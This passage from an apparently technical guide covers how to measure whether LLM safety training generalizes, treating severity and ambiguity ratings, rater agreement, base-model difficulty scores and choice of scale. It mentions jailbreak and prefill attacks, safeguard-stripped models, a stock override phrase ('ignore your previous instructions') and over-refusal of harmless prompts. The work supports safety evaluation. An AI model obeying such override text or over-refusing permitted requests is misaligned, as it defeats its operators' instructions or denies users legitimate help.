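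The relationship is also weak in Hu and colleagues' data, where 12.8% of prompts with some harmful content got a harmful response, compared with 8.1% of safe prompts. Category made a bigger difference. When a prompt had harmful sexual content, the response did too in 24.9% of cases, while the same figure for the other three categories ranged from 7.3% to 11.3%. A set of sexual requests would therefore not be comparable to a set of hateful ones of equal severity, even for a model whose training covered both equally well.

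Hu and colleagues also give a small example of holding severity equal, though between models rather than sets. GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 had answered different prompts, so they standardized both models' harmful-response rates to the same mix of prompt severity. The rates were then 11.8% for GPT-4 and 11.2% for GPT-5.1. The 95% interval for the difference ran from about −3.7 to +5.1 percentage points, so we can't tell from these data which model is safer.

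A researcher can check this before matching by tabulating each set's harmful-response rate by severity level. If the rate does not vary with severity in either set, there is no reason to match on severity.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of requests that two raters put at the same level. It has two weaknesses. Two people who put nearly everything at "high" will agree most of the time even if they rate carelessly, and confusing low with high counts no more than confusing medium with high. Krippendorff's alpha deals with both. It is

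$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the average distance between two ratings of the same request, and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect by chance, the average distance between any two ratings in the whole pool, whichever requests they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. For ordered levels the distance has to grow with the number of levels between the ratings. A common choice is the squared difference, which makes low against medium cost 1 and low against high cost 4.

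Suppose, as another invented case, that two raters try out the three-level rubric on ten in-distribution requests:

1. They both choose low for 2 requests, medium for 2 and high for 4. On the other 2 requests, one rater chooses medium and the other high.
2. Two requests have a squared difference of 1 and eight have 0, so $D_o = 2/10 = 0.20$.
3. The 20 ratings consist of 4 lows, 6 mediums and 10 highs, which form 190 possible pairs. Among these are 24 low–medium pairs and 60 medium–high pairs at a cost of 1, and 40 low–high pairs at a cost of 4. The total is 244, so $D_e = 244/190 = 1.28$.
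4. Alpha is $1 - 0.20/1.28 = 0.84$.

The table adds two variants. In every row, the raters choose the same level for 8 of 10 requests, but alpha ranges from 0.84 to below zero.

| Ten requests | Both low | Both medium | Both high | Medium and high | Low and high | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| In-distribution, with larger disagreements | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.38 |
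| Chemical weapons only | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

The second row shows why the order of the levels matters, because mistaking low for high is a much worse error than being off by one level. The last row uses the held-out set of chemical-weapons requests, where nearly every rating is high. The raters disagree exactly as much as in the first row, but two ratings picked at random would hardly ever differ, so their agreement as measured by alpha is no better than chance.

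A low alpha on one set doesn't by itself show that the raters did worse there. Each set's alpha should be reported next to its share of exact agreement and its mix of severity levels. For the chemical-weapons set, the sensible conclusion is that the raters can tell the requests are severe but can't reliably say which are less severe, so splitting the set into medium and high strata would sort the requests by noise.

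Weighted kappa is similar to alpha but works only for exactly two raters. It calculates chance disagreement from each rater's own mix of levels instead of from the common pool, and with squared differences it also gives 0.84 for the first row. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. A version of alpha for ordered levels bases the distance between two levels on how many ratings lie between them, and it gives 0.78. Anyone who reports an alpha should therefore say which distance it uses.

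### Agreement in practice

In *DisaBench*, all four raters scored every prompt. All of them had expertise in AI testing, accessibility or inclusive design, and their lived experience covered several kinds of disability. They agreed well on which type of disability a prompt concerned (an alpha of 0.86), less well on how harmful the prompt was (0.63), and only moderately on the three severity dimensions (0.43 to 0.56). The raters' median scores for harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. But when Kim and colleagues ranked the harm categories by each rater's scores, the rankings correlated at 0.99.

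These results are consistent with each other if the raters agree on which requests are worse but use the numbers differently. A rater who rates every request one level higher than a colleague produces the same ranking, but alpha counts each difference as disagreement.

A "level 3" therefore has no fixed meaning apart from the rater who assigned it. Suppose the rater with a median of 4 had scored the in-distribution set and the rater with a median of 2 had scored the held-out set. Matching 3s with 3s would pair fairly mild in-distribution requests with fairly serious held-out ones, because the first rater is harsher than the second, and a researcher couldn't detect the mismatch from the scores. If every rater scores both sets, a harsh rater raises the scores in both by about the same amount, so the two sets can still be compared.

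Researchers shouldn't match on the severity labels that came with the datasets. Requests that two teams both label "severe" may be a level or more apart, even if the teams' rubrics look alike. One group of raters needs to rescore the pooled requests. When different raters must score different requests, subtracting each rater's average makes their scores roughly comparable, provided that the researcher assigned requests to raters at random.

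The correlation of 0.99 is less reassuring than it looks, because it compares category averages, while matching works on individual requests. Each category has at least ten prompts, and averaging removes most of the noise in individual scores. Two raters could agree perfectly that requests about physical harm are worse than requests about contested terms, and still disagree about which physical-harm requests are the worst.

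Averaging over raters helps here as well. If one rating has reliability $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of the average of $k$ ratings at

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

If we treat the alphas of 0.43 to 0.56 as reliabilities, the average of four raters would have a reliability of about 0.75 to 0.84. This calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from one workplace or share a background. Even so, four mediocre ratings are a much better basis for matching than one. The remaining noise can still leave part of the severity difference in the matched gap.

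Severity ratings also depend on who the raters are. Kim and colleagues report that each rater's highest-scoring categories matched that person's own experience of disability, though this is a little hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings. If a held-out set concerns harms the raters know at first hand and the in-distribution set does not, they may rate the held-out set as more severe for that reason alone. A panel with mixed backgrounds reduces the problem, and breaking down the ratings by rater will at least reveal it.

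Agreement was even worse on the responses. Two raters judged whether each of the 525 responses was harmful, and they disagreed on 27% of them. The average kappa was 0.31. The harm rate was 17.5% among the responses they agreed on, and 23.6% after a fifth person settled the disputes. That difference is larger than many generalization gaps, so careful severity ratings won't make a comparison reliable if the judge is unreliable.

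### Models as raters

Rating 2,000 requests three times each takes 6,000 judgements, many of them about unpleasant material, which makes it appealing to use a language model instead. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o score the severity of their requests. To reduce the work, they scored only the most explicit wording of each intent and gave the same score to its euphemistic and innocent-looking versions. This guarantees that rewording a request can't change its score, but it also copies any mistake to all the versions and assumes that a vague version is as harmful a request as the explicit one.

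*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how models use a harm scale. It collects 1,580 associations that language models tend to make between social groups and traits, such as linking women with administrative jobs. A panel of 247 people in the UK and 23 language models rated from 1 to 5 how far each association reinforces a harmful stereotype. The exact figures may not transfer to requests, because rating a stereotype differs from rating what someone could do with an answer.

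The models agreed with each other more than the people did. For a typical association, the standard deviation across raters was 0.61 for models and 1.00 for people. The models also gave fewer 5s, the top score (1.7% of ratings against 5.2% for the people), mostly giving 4s instead. But their average scores per association were more spread out than the people's (a standard deviation of 0.76 against 0.59), so the models did not distinguish less between items. The difference in spread may be because noisy human ratings tend to average out towards the middle.

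Models rate items a 5 less often than people do, which mainly affects matching in the most severe stratum. If "high" means only a 5, a model will put about a third as many items there as people would, which may leave too few to compare. Merging levels 4 and 5 largely fixes this.

Bias that differs by topic is a bigger problem. Compared with the human panel, the models rated stereotypes about age, religion, income, education and immigration status as less harmful, by 0.13 to 0.31 points, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful, by 0.12. Le Jeune and colleagues found the same pattern in models from nearly every provider after adjusting for each model's overall harshness. If the in-distribution set were about gender and the held-out set about income or religion, a model's ratings would misstate the difference in severity between the sets by a quarter to nearly half a point. Averaging over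 many models wouldn't help, since they share the bias, and their close agreement would make the ratings look trustworthy. The human panel isn't a neutral standard either, as about 90% of its members were White and all lived in one country.

Hu and colleagues tested model graders directly on prompts. GPT-5 gave the same level as the human annotators in 91.8% of decisions and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 88.7%. But each prompt counted as four decisions, one per category, and a grader that always answered "safe" would have matched 83% of them. Matching harmful requests by severity requires telling the harmful levels apart, which the graders did much less well. Of the hateful prompts that people rated medium, DeepSeek gave the same rating to only 53%. Adding sample ratings to the graders' instructions made little difference.

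A guard model's confidence is a poor substitute for a severity rating, because a guard can assign a probability near 1 to "unsafe" even when the violation is only a petty insult. Yin and colleagues found that this probability is only weakly related to how severe a response is.

Model ratings are still usable if people check them on both sets. The researcher can have people rate a random sample of, say, 200 requests from each set, then calculate the model's average error for each. An error of 0.3 points has little effect on the matching if it occurs in both sets, but if it occurs in only one, the matched pairs will differ in severity by about that much. In that case, the researcher should correct the ratings before matching or have people rate everything.

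## Rating how ambiguous or clearly malicious a request is

Two requests can be equally severe and still get very different treatment from a model:

- "My ex changed her email password. How do I get in without her noticing?"
- "How do I get into an email account when I don't have the password or the recovery phone?"

The same instructions would answer both the request about the ex and the one about the missing recovery phone, so both belong at medium severity. But the person asking about the ex has said they intend to break in, while most people who ask about the missing recovery phone have probably locked themselves out. If the in-distribution set consists of openly malicious requests and the held-out set consists of requests with an innocent reading, the gap between their results can stay large after matching on severity, even if the safety training carried over perfectly.

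Severity raters need to be told to assume the harmful use when a request could be innocent. Otherwise they will rate the recovery-phone question as mild because the asker is probably honest.

### Intent class and ambiguity

Intent class is a coarse rating of how clearly malicious a prompt is. Yuan and colleagues assign one of three classes from the prompt alone. A benign prompt is clearly not harmful. A dual-use prompt has unclear intent and may look innocent, but it could serve a malicious purpose. A malicious prompt states or strongly implies an intent to harm. Ambiguity needs a separate rating because it concerns what the model should do rather than what the person wants.

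1. Pool and shuffle the two sets, and hide the sources and the model's answers, as for severity.
2. Give all raters the same short policy on what the model should help with. Without one, two people may disagree only because they imagine different rules.
3. Ask at least five people, working independently, whether the model should give a full answer or refuse. The word "full" matters because many models now give partial answers, and a rater who pictures a vague overview will be more lenient than one who pictures exact instructions.
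4. Ask other people to choose the intent class. Someone who has just marked a request as malicious will feel bound to vote for refusal, and the two ratings will then measure the same thing.
5. Record the most common intent class, the number of votes to refuse, and the spread of those votes.

A simple measure of spread is the share of rater pairs that disagree. If $m$ of $n$ raters would refuse, then

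$$A = \frac{m(n-m)}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Five raters form 10 pairs. If three would refuse and two would answer, 3 × 2 = 6 pairs disagree, so $A$ is 0.6, the highest value possible with five raters. A 4–1 split gives 0.4, and a unanimous vote gives 0.

The invented votes below show why one rating can't replace the other.

| Request | Most common intent class | Votes to refuse | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
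| Getting into an ex's email unnoticed | Malicious | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Getting into an email account without the recovery phone | Dual-use | 2 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Exact steps for making a nerve agent, from someone who claims to teach chemistry | Dual-use | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| A limerick to embarrass a bald boss at a party | Malicious | 1 of 5 | 0.4 |

The chemistry teacher may be genuine, but nobody thinks the model should provide the steps. The limerick is meant to hurt, but four of the five raters would still write it.

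Averaging numerical codes for the intent classes loses information. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) includes a grading prompt that scores benign requests 0, dual-use requests 0.5 and malicious requests 1. If half the raters choose benign and half choose malicious, the average is 0.5, the same as when all of them choose dual-use.

The spread also doesn't show which way the raters lean, since a 4–1 vote to refuse and a 4–1 vote to answer both give 0.4. The number of votes to refuse is more useful for sorting requests into strata. With five raters, a researcher could call a request clear if four or five would refuse and contested if two or three would. If at most one would refuse, the request doesn't belong in a harmful-response rate.

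Five votes give only a rough estimate of how ambiguous a single request is. If people in general are evenly split on a request, there is a 19% chance that at least four of five raters vote to refuse, which would class it as clear. Averages over a whole set are more dependable. On average, $A$ neither overstates nor understates disagreement, however many raters there are, so comparing the average $A$ of the two sets works well even with a small panel.

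### Where disagreement comes from

Not all of the spread is ambiguity in the request. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes three sources of disagreement, with examples in which language models did the labelling:

- Operational failures, such as labelling the prompt when the task was to label the response.
- Policy ambiguity, where the rules don't settle a case such as a harmful request framed as hypothetical.
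- Value pluralism, where raters hold different views, for instance about sexual content.

Rater errors shouldn't count as ambiguity. One way to estimate them is to show each rater some requests twice, a few days apart. A rater who changes their vote on a request is probably careless or undecided. If this happens more often on the held-out set, that set will look more ambiguous than it is.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, studied agreement on prompts chosen to be difficult. They trained three classifiers on part of WildGuardMix and used them to select other prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then described each user's goal in a sentence and rated the prompt as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. The resulting dataset, AIMS, contains 1,275 prompts,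 225 of which had more than one rater. After the researchers merged the four levels into safe and harmful, agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.55).

The students' labels differed from the original WildGuardMix labels for 27.5% of the prompts. Of all prompts, 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Most of these changes may reflect the difficulty of the prompts rather than bad original labels, because the students also disagreed with each other. If they called about half the prompts harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means that two students disagreed on roughly 22% of prompts, nearly as often as they disagreed with the original labels. Ferrao and colleagues did find the new labels slightly better for training a safety classifier, which scored a mean F1 of 0.811 with them and 0.800 with the old ones.

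Raters using the AIMS scale report how certain they are, which takes less work than collecting five votes. But a rater can be confident and still disagree with everyone else. One AIMS example, a request for an insult for someone with a hairy back, was rated completely harmful, though other people could easily disagree. Self-reported certainty is best used to decide which requests need more raters.

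Ambiguity is also hard to compare across AIMS prompts because each student mainly labelled a different slice of the 0.35 to 0.65 range. A strict student would make their slice look more harmful than the neighbouring ones.

People agree much more when prompts are written to fit the classes. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to write 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the intent of every prompt, and the researchers discarded sets that still failed after revision. Four human annotators then accepted the intent labels of all the benign and malicious prompts and 97.8% of the dual-use ones. This supports the class definitions, but real user requests have not been filtered this way.

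Uppaal and colleagues kept the task fixed because malicious and benign prompts can otherwise differ in more than intent. If the two sets are collected separately, for example, the malicious prompts may be more specific or technical. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, attribute part of measured refusal to blatant wording, so even two sets of malicious requests may not be comparable if one is worded much more bluntly.

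### Results by intent class

Yuan and colleagues' tests of safe-completion training at OpenAI show how much a result can depend on the mix of intents in the prompts. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, removed personal details, and generated four responses to each prompt from every model. A reasoning model classified each prompt's intent and judged whether each response violated OpenAI's content policy. It also rated the potential harm from unsafe responses on four levels, from negligible to high, based on its severity and likelihood.

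The controlled comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse and the other to help as far as is safe. The second comparison used two released models, the refusal-trained o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but also differed from o3 in architecture and data.

| Effect of moving from refusal training to safe completion | Dual-use prompts | Malicious prompts |
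|---|---|---|
| Share of safe responses, controlled pair | Higher | About the same |
| Share of safe responses, o3 to GPT-5 Thinking | 9 points higher | 10 points higher |
| Harm level of the unsafe responses, both pairs | Mostly a shift from moderate to low or negligible | Fewer at the high level, more at the low level |

In the controlled comparison, a test set of malicious prompts would show no difference in how often the model was unsafe after the new training, while a set of dual-use prompts would show an improvement. If a researcher's in-distribution set were mostly malicious and the held-out set mostly dual-use, the new training would seem to help only on unfamiliar requests. The researcher might then conclude that the new training generalizes better, when the difference actually came from the intent behind the requests.

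The failures also differed in severity. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an area where most dangerous queries are dual-use, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. Two models with the same harmful-response rate on contested requests could therefore pose quite different risks.

These results don't fully isolate intent, because most dual-use prompts concerned illicit behaviour and so category differed along with intent. Yuan and colleagues also say that their grader leaned towards labelling dual-use prompts malicious, which would make the two classes look more alike than they are.

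### When "harmful" prompts are not harmful

Researchers often build held-out sets from published prompts and trust the labels. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues audit one published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, ten in each of 16 categories, that Chu and colleagues wrote to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. Chu and colleagues reported that, without any jailbreak, models fulfilled 31% to 52% of the prompts overall, and some models fulfilled 80% to 94% in some categories.

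The prompts themselves explain much of this. One of the adult-content prompts reads "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?", and answering it would break no reasonable reading of the policies. Chouldechova and colleagues then checked the ten political prompts one by one against OpenAI's policy of the time:

- **Clear violation if answered (1 prompt):** how to target undecided voters with AI-generated political messages.
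- **Borderline (7 prompts):** for example, "Can you assist in building an AI system for political lobbying?" This could be a question about what the model is able to do, and it is debatable whether general advice would count as facilitating lobbying.
- **Clearly allowed (2 prompts):** requests for campaign policy proposals and for social media posts. Neither gives any details of the campaign.

The audit's ratings depend partly on how Llama 3 answered the prompts. For instance, the request for policy proposals counts as allowed unless a model invents the proposals. Ratings for matching should use the request alone, so a researcher reusing these prompts would need to collect new votes.

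Suppose a held-out set had the same proportions as the political prompts: 10% clear violations, 70% borderline and 20% allowed. Suppose also that a model correctly refused every clear violation and answered every allowed prompt. With a judge that counted every full answer as harmful, the model's harmful-response rate would be 20% if it refused all the borderline prompts and 90% if it answered them all. If the in-distribution set contained only clear violations and the model refused them all, the raw gap between the two sets would be between 20 and 90 points without any failure of generalization. Matching on severity wouldn't fix this, since a request can be mild and still be a clear violation. Ten prompts from one category are too few to estimate how common the problem is across published sets, but they are a good reason to have people read a set before using it.

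The label "malicious" can mislead in the opposite direction, since models may respond safely to most prompts that carry it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 responses from seven open-weight models to about 6,000 prompts. The sources of the prompts had labelled 53% of them malicious, but a judge model found only 1,535 responses harmful. Even if all the harmful responses were to prompts labelled malicious, at least 93% of the responses to those prompts were safe. Only 8.5% of all prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven models.

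In two of the four sources, "malicious" means prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions and need not ask for anything dangerous. Those two sources supplied 2,658 of the 3,178 prompts labelled malicious (84%). The other 520 came from AdvBench, where the label means a harmful instruction. The results therefore don't show that the models refuse 93% of harmful requests. A researcher who matched prompts on the published label could pair "ignore your previous instructions" with a request for malware.

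Openly malicious requests may be too easy to show how well a model's safety training generalizes, even when they are labeled accurately. If the model refuses nearly all of them in both sets, the gap in refusal rates will be close to zero, no matter how badly the training generalizes to less obvious requests.

### What to do with contested requests

In the running invented example, matching on severity reduced the gap from 10.3 points to 1.9. Suppose five raters now vote on the low-severity requests, and each request turns out to be either clear or contested.

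| Low-severity requests | In-distribution: requests | Harmful answers | Held-out: requests | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 10 | 180 | 18 | 10% in both sets |
| Contested | 100 | 30 | 420 | 126 | 30% in both sets |
| All | 200 | 40 | 600 | 144 | 20% and 24% |

The 4-point difference among low-severity requests comes entirely from the larger share of contested requests in the held-out set (70% against 50%). Matching that share as well would reduce the matched gap from 1.9 points to 1.1, if the sets don't differ in ambiguity at the other severity levels.

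Matching on ambiguity suits the claim that refusal transfers to a new category. It requires 10,000 judgements for 2,000 requests with five votes each, and splitting every severity level in two leaves fewer requests in each stratum. The rate of "harmful" answers still includes requests that many raters would have answered, so some of those answers are not really mistakes. Matching on ambiguity is over-matching if the researcher wants to know whether training on blatant requests extends to ambiguous ones.

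**Reporting separately** means giving one gap for clear requests and another for contested ones, so readers can decide how much the contested answers matter. These gaps are less precise than a single combined one. In the example, the 95% interval for the difference between the sets would be about 7 points either way for clear low-severity requests and 10 for contested ones, so the data couldn't rule out a real difference of 4 points in either group.

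Removing the contested requests gives the least disputed count of failures, because nearly everyone agrees that the model should have refused what remains. Here it would shrink the held-out set by 42% and reduce the raw gap from 10.3 points to 3.9. The remaining sets would still differ in severity, so they would still need matching. More seriously, the result would apply only to requests that people find easy to judge, and a model may have most of its trouble with the ambiguous ones. In OpenAI's controlled comparison, removing the dual-use prompts would have hidden the main gain in how often the model responded safely.

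For most transfer claims, the best compromise is to match the sets on ambiguity and publish the rates for clear and contested requests alongside the matched gap. Requests that nearly all raters would answer should be removed from both sets, and are more useful for testing whether the model refuses too much. A company estimating how often its users' harmful requests succeed should keep the contested ones, at the rate users send them.

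## Using untuned base models to measure how hard a set is

To measure how readily a language model answers the requests in each set, a researcher can give both sets to the model as it was before safety training and count the harmful answers. Ratings of severity, intent and ambiguity don't measure this, because they record how people read a request.

### The procedure

1. Choose a reference model that has never seen the safety data. The usual choice is the base model from which the developers made the tuned model.
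2. Put every request from both sets into one prompt format that a base model can handle.
3. Sample $k$ responses to each request, with the same temperature and length limit throughout. Temperature sets how much chance goes into the choice of each word. At zero a model gives the same response every time, so ten samples would be worth no more than one.
4. Cut off whatever follows the answer. Base models often carry on and write the user's next question too.
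5. Give the responses to the judge that scores the tuned model, with the same instructions, and hide which model and which set they came from.
6. Check that the responses make sense and that the model is able to answer requests of this kind at all.
7. Divide the number of harmful responses by $k$. A request that gets 12 harmful responses out of 16 has a difficulty of 75%.

A set's base rate is the average difficulty of its requests. In the running invented example, the base rate is 50% for the in-distribution set and 70% for the held-out set. The held-out requests were more likely to get harmful answers before any safety training, and the raw gap of 10.3 points is not adjusted for this.

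### Prompt format

The prompt format has to keep the base model from replying to a question with more questions, which a judge would score as harmless.

One solution is to rewrite each request as the beginning of an answer. "Write ten reviews of my café as ten different customers" becomes "Ten reviews of the café, each by a different customer: 1." In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) converted existing sets of harmful requests in this way to test models straight after pretraining. But this makes a harmful continuation more likely, because the text has already started to answer the request. Kumar and colleagues used a stronger version as an attack, forcing models to begin with the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of a harmful answer. After standard DPO, their Llama model gave harmful answers to 41.6% of these prompts, compared with 15.6% to 28.9% on the three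 outside benchmarks. The prompts also differed, so the opening may not explain the whole difference.

Another solution is to put the request after a few harmless questions with direct answers, then end the prompt with the word "Answer:". This keeps the wording of the request intact, which matters if the researcher also wants to match the sets on how clearly malicious the requests are. The sample answers must not include refusals, because the base model would imitate them. Both sets should get the same sample questions and answers, translated if the held-out set is in another language.

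It is worth trying both formats on about 100 requests from each set. If the difference between the base rates changes a lot between formats, the format is producing part of that difference, and the researcher should report the results for both.

### The number of samples

If a request's true difficulty is $p$, the standard error of its measured difficulty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}} .$$

At a true difficulty of 50%, that is 25 points with 4 samples, 12.5 with 16 and about 6 with 64.

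If the scores are only used to estimate a set's average difficulty, each request needs few samples. For a set of 1,000 requests whose true difficulties are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the standard error of the average is 1.6 points with one sample per request, 1.0 with ten and 0.9 with 64, so money is better spent on more requests than on more samples.

Sorting requests into strata takes more samples because each request needs its own reliable score. If the middle stratum runs from 30% to 70%, a request with a true difficulty of 50% lands in it 38% of the time with 4 samples, 92% with 16 and over 99% with 64. Even with 64 samples, requests close to a boundary will often land on the wrong side.

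Too few samples per request can also make the sets look matched when they aren't. If a request gets 2 harmful responses out of 4, the best estimate of its true difficulty lies between 50% and the average for its set. That average is 50% for the in-distribution set and 70% for the held-out set, so held-out requests that score 50% are harder on average than in-distribution requests with the same score. If true difficulties follow a beta(1, 1) distribution in the in-distribution set and a beta(1.4, 0.6) distribution in the held-out set, held-out requests with 2 harmful responses out of 4 have an average true difficulty of about 57%. With 32 harmful responses out of 64, the average is about 51%.

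### Hardness mined from a model's own samples

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used much the same procedure to choose training data. They took 5,000 prompts that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak such as role play, and sampled 64 responses to each at a temperature of 1. A response counted as harmful if at least two of three judge models labeled it harmful, and a prompt's hardness was the share of its responses that were harmful. They then trained the model on the hardest prompts, each paired with one of the model's own safe responses.

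With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,607 prompts never got a harmful response, 5 always did and 2,388 fell in between. Of those in between, 31% scored below 5%. More than half of the prompts therefore tie at zero, and the scores can't rank them against each other, although the true rate for a prompt that scored zero out of 64 could be as high as 4.6%. The scores are probably this low because Llama-3-8B-Instruct already has safety training. A model without any should give more widely spread scores.

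The scores identify prompts that matter for training. After training on the hardest half of the usable prompts, mixed with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, the model gave harmful answers to 5.1% of test jailbreaks. After training on a random half with the same harmless prompts, it did so for 7.9%. However, the model trained on the hardest half also refused 49.0% of harmless lookalikes in one test, compared with 30.0% for the model trained on a random half. Without the harmless prompts in training, the choice of half made little difference to safety.

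Scores used to match test sets would have to come from a model without the safety training under test, because otherwise the sets would be matched on the tuned model's own failures. Gupta and colleagues warn that their score depends on the model and doesn't show that a prompt is intrinsically hard, which is one reason to measure difficulty with many models.

### Alternatives to the base model

A model instruction-tuned without safety data avoids the prompt-format problem, because it can be prompted in the same way as the safety-tuned model. A developer can make one by repeating the instruction tuning with every refusal removed from the data. Outside researchers usually can't, because few companies release their instruction data or intermediate models.

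Kumar and colleagues instead started from released chat models whose safeguards others had removed. Before the new safety training, these models gave harmful answers to between 73.1% and 94.4% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. The Llama version did so for at least 90% of requests on all three benchmarks. A model that answers nearly every request is a good starting point for a training experiment, but it is a poor measure of difficulty because most requests get almost the same score.

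An ordinary released "instruct" model can't serve as an untuned reference, since it has usually had safety training. In many papers, "base" means whatever model the researchers started from, which can be misleading. For example, the "base" in Gupta and colleagues' results is Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Strata and baselines

Researchers can use the scores to sort the requests into difficulty strata, say under 30%, 30% to 70% and over 70%, and compare the tuned model's rates on the two sets within each stratum.

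Two sets equally difficult for an untuned model may not remain so after safety training. Kumar and colleagues' Yi model started with harmful-response rates of 74.2% on SorryBench and 73.1% on AdvBench. After standard DPO, the rates were 17.8% and 2.1%. Both sets come from outside the training data, so familiarity with the requests alone doesn't explain the gap. AdvBench consists mostly of blunt commands, which may have become easier to refuse after safety training. Strata based on untuned-model difficulty can therefore supplement ratings of severity and clarity of malice, but not replace them.

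The scores can also serve as a baseline. Here the researcher leaves the sets as they are and asks how far the rate fell on each. Economists call this comparison "difference in differences" and use it to evaluate policies, for instance by comparing the change in employment in a state that raised its minimum wage with the change in a state that didn't. If $b$ is the base model's rate, $t$ the tuned model's rate, and the subscripts $H$ and $I$ stand for the held-out and in-distribution sets, then

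$$(b_H - t_H) - (b_I - t_I) = (70.0 - 17.7) - (50.0 - 7.4) = 52.3 - 42.6 = 9.7 \text{ points}.$$

The rate fell 9.7 points more on the held-out set, so by this measure the training worked better on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones.

### The choice of scale

Comparing proportional reductions instead leads to the opposite conclusion, because the tuned model's rate is 85% lower than the base model's on the in-distribution set but only 75% lower on the held-out set. A third option is to compare log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the scale used in logistic regression. The log-odds fall by 2.53 on the in-distribution set and 2.38 on the held-out set.

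To see why the scales disagree, consider what "the training worked equally well on both sets" would mean on each one.

| Scale | In-distribution fall | Held-out fall | Held-out rate if the falls were equal | Verdict on the actual 17.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 42.6 | 52.3 | 27.4% | Better than equal |
| Relative | 85% | 75% | 10.4% | Worse than equal |
| Log-odds | 2.53 | 2.38 | 15.7% | Slightly worse than equal |

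More data won't settle which of these expectations is right, because each is a different definition of equal success. For the last row, with one sample per request and the four rates treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the two falls in log-odds is about −0.20 to 0.48, so the training may have worked equally well on both sets by that definition. The differences on the other two scales are too large to be due to chance, and they point in opposite directions.

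Each scale suits a different question:

- **Points** count harmful answers prevented per 100 requests, which is what someone estimating total harm wants to know. They can give impossible expectations. If the held-out base rate were 40%, an equal fall of 42.6 points would take it below zero.
- **Relative falls** make sense if safety training works like a filter that stops a fixed share of the harmful answers the model would otherwise give. But the verdict depends on which outcome the researcher counts. Safe answers rose from 50% to 92.6% on the in-distribution set, a factor of 1.9, and from 30% to 82.3% on the held-out set, a factor of 2.7. Now the held-out set comes out ahead.
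- **Log-odds** avoid both problems, since they never predict an impossible rate and give the same verdict for harmful and safe answers. They are harder to explain, and they magnify small errors when rates are low.

Judges do make such errors. When Kumar and colleagues had people check their judge model's labels, 13 of the 100 responses labeled safe were harmful. Suppose the judge in the invented example missed 20 harmful answers from the tuned model on the in-distribution set and none on the held-out set. The true in-distribution rate would be 9.4%, and the log-odds would fall by 2.27 instead of 2.53, which is less than the fall on the held-out set.

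Log-odds are a reasonable default for a claim about transfer unless one of the rates is close to zero, because a handful of answers then decides the result. Before running the tuned model, the researcher should write down which measure they chose and why. They should also publish all four rates so that readers can calculate the other measures.

An even better approach is to compare sets that start at the same rate, so that the choice of scale matters less. The scales can disagree about which set improved more only if one set has the higher rate both before and after training. If both sets start at the same rate, the one that ends lower has improved more on every scale. Comparing requests within a difficulty stratum makes the starting rates approximately equal.

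The choice of reference model can matter as much as the scale. In the earlier figures for the invented example, the model with instruction tuning but no safety training had harmful-response rates of 60.0% in-distribution and 45.0% held-out. Relative to that model, safety training reduced the rates by 52.6 and 27.3 points, or 88% and 61%, and the reduction is smaller for the held-out set on every scale. These results are consistent with the base model's if instruction tuning made the model's answers to in-distribution requests more complete and also taught it to decline some held-out requests. Measuring from the base model would then count refusals learned in instruction tuning as an effect of safety training, so the instruction-tuned model is the better baseline.

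### A real case

Kumar and colleagues report a similar result. Their method, Staged-Competence, trains the model on easy examples before hard ones. It scores difficulty using one response per prompt from the model before safety training. An example counts as easy if this response is closer in meaning to the safe answer in the training data than to the unsafe one. A separate language model measures this closeness by turning text into numerical vectors. This takes less compute than judging 64 samples, but it works only for requests that come with both a safe and an unsafe answer.

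With this method, the harmful-response rate was 7.5% on harm categories that each make up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 29.7% after standard DPO. On the other categories, the rate was 4.4%, compared with 16.5% after standard DPO. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the gain is largest for the categories with the least training data.

The 29.7% and 16.5% are therefore not the rates of an untuned model. The comparison shows how much better one kind of safety training works than another, so it can't show how much of the effect of safety training carries over to thinly covered categories. Measuring that would require each category's rate before any of this training, but the paper breaks down those earlier rates only by benchmark.

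The conclusion also depends on the scale.

| Categories | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence | Fall in points | Relative fall | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
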